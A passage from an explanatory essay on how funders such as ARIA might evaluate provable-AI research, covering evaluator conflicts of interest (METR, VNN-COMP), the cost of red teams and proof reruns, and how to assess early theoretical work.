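A provable AI program could settle these terms before granting any money. The evaluators should be free to publish their verdict, the exact statement that the company proved, and the full list of assumptions, whatever else the company keeps secret. Formal proofs have one advantage here over METR's estimates, which is that outsiders could check them without seeing sensitive information. ARIA wants to develop certificates that make this possible, and one of them would let anyone confirm the 40-amp rule without a copy of the network. They would still need the laboratory's measurements to know whether real batteries behave like the model.

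### Finding evaluators without ties

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but the company let METR use its models for free. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. An evaluator that offends a company could lose that access and may then have little to evaluate.

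The experts on verifying neural networks also have ties to the tools they would judge. Six of the nine people who wrote the VNN-COMP report had tools in the competition. One of the competition's two sponsors was MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, and two of the entries need MATLAB. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because most people who understand network verifiers well enough to judge them also build them.

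VNN-COMP deals with this by leaving little to judgment. The organisers run each tool automatically on equal-cost machines, and they publish the problems, the results and the scoring programs, so anyone who suspects favouritism can recalculate the scores. The same approach would work for rerunning the battery team's proof and for measuring temperatures.

It wouldn't work for auditing the specification, because someone has to decide what "safe" should mean. The best protection for that audit is probably a panel whose members want different things. For example, the operator wants a battery that charges quickly, while an insurer worries about fires and has no reason to care whether the team's method becomes popular. Paying the panel from the funder's budget and publishing its members' ties would also help. If every available formal-methods specialist has worked with the team, the funder will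 have to use one of them and disclose the connection.

### What evaluation costs

Money spent on evaluators can't go to research. ARIA's budget for its cybersecurity red team equals 9 to 14 percent of what it is spending on the eight projects. If Apogee is the evaluator in Intrinsic Cognitive Security, its contract is worth about a fifth as much as the three development contracts with published amounts combined. The true share is lower, because Collins Aerospace also leads a development team there and its contract isn't among those three.

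A simple calculation gives a rough idea of when this pays for itself. Suppose a program has eight teams and plans to give each another £1 million, and two of them have claims that would fail a proper test. If the evaluators catch a failing claim with probability *c*, and the funder then spends that team's money on something better, then

*expected money redirected = 2 × c × £1 million*

An evaluation that costs £1 million redirects at least that much if *c* is at least one half. This calculation leaves out the chance that the evaluators wrongly reject a sound claim. It also leaves out the benefit to everyone else of knowing which claims are true, which may be a safety program's main reason to test them.

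The order of the battery tests keeps the cost down. Rerunning the proof comes first and takes a few days, so the funder doesn't pay for six weeks of attacks on a claim with a gap in its proof. Programs can also share equipment. The time limits for all 3,618 problems in VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so the 13 tools would have needed only about 1,900 hours on rented machines even if each had used all the time allowed on every problem. The organisers found the cost high for a volunteer competition and have released their testing software so that teams can practise on their own computers.

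Sharing doesn't reduce staff costs, which are the main expense of a red team or a specification audit. A program with only two small teams may not be able to afford all six tests. It should probably keep the proof test and the audit, and describe its results as claims about a model rather than a machine.

### When there is only theory to evaluate

Some provable AI research is years away from producing anything like a battery controller. For example, ARIA funds mathematicians to design a common language for modelling many kinds of system, including ones that mix software, physics and chance. A red team has nothing to attack in this work, and a pass mark such as "prove five theorems" would encourage people to choose easy ones.

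An evaluator can still find out whether a language is useful for its intended purpose. ARIA's thesis lists dozens of example applications, including medical-device controllers, wastewater plants and vaccine supply chains. Once the language had a first version, the funder could draw five of these at random and ask engineers who had not helped design the language to write a model of each. The funder would learn which systems the engineers could describe, how long they took and what they had to leave out. If they couldn't express how a battery ages, for example, the theorists would have a specific problem to work on.

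This would be a poor basis for a go/no-go decision in the first year or two. A language that is awkward at first may turn out to be the right foundation, and another may handle all five examples because someone added a special rule for each. None of the practices in DARPA's programs would let a funder tell these cases apart at that stage. The funder has to rely on the judgment of other mathematicians, many of whom will have ties to the people they are evaluating. It can reasonably keep the early grants small, and it can ask each theory team to name the first practical claim its work should make possible and the date by which somebody could test it.
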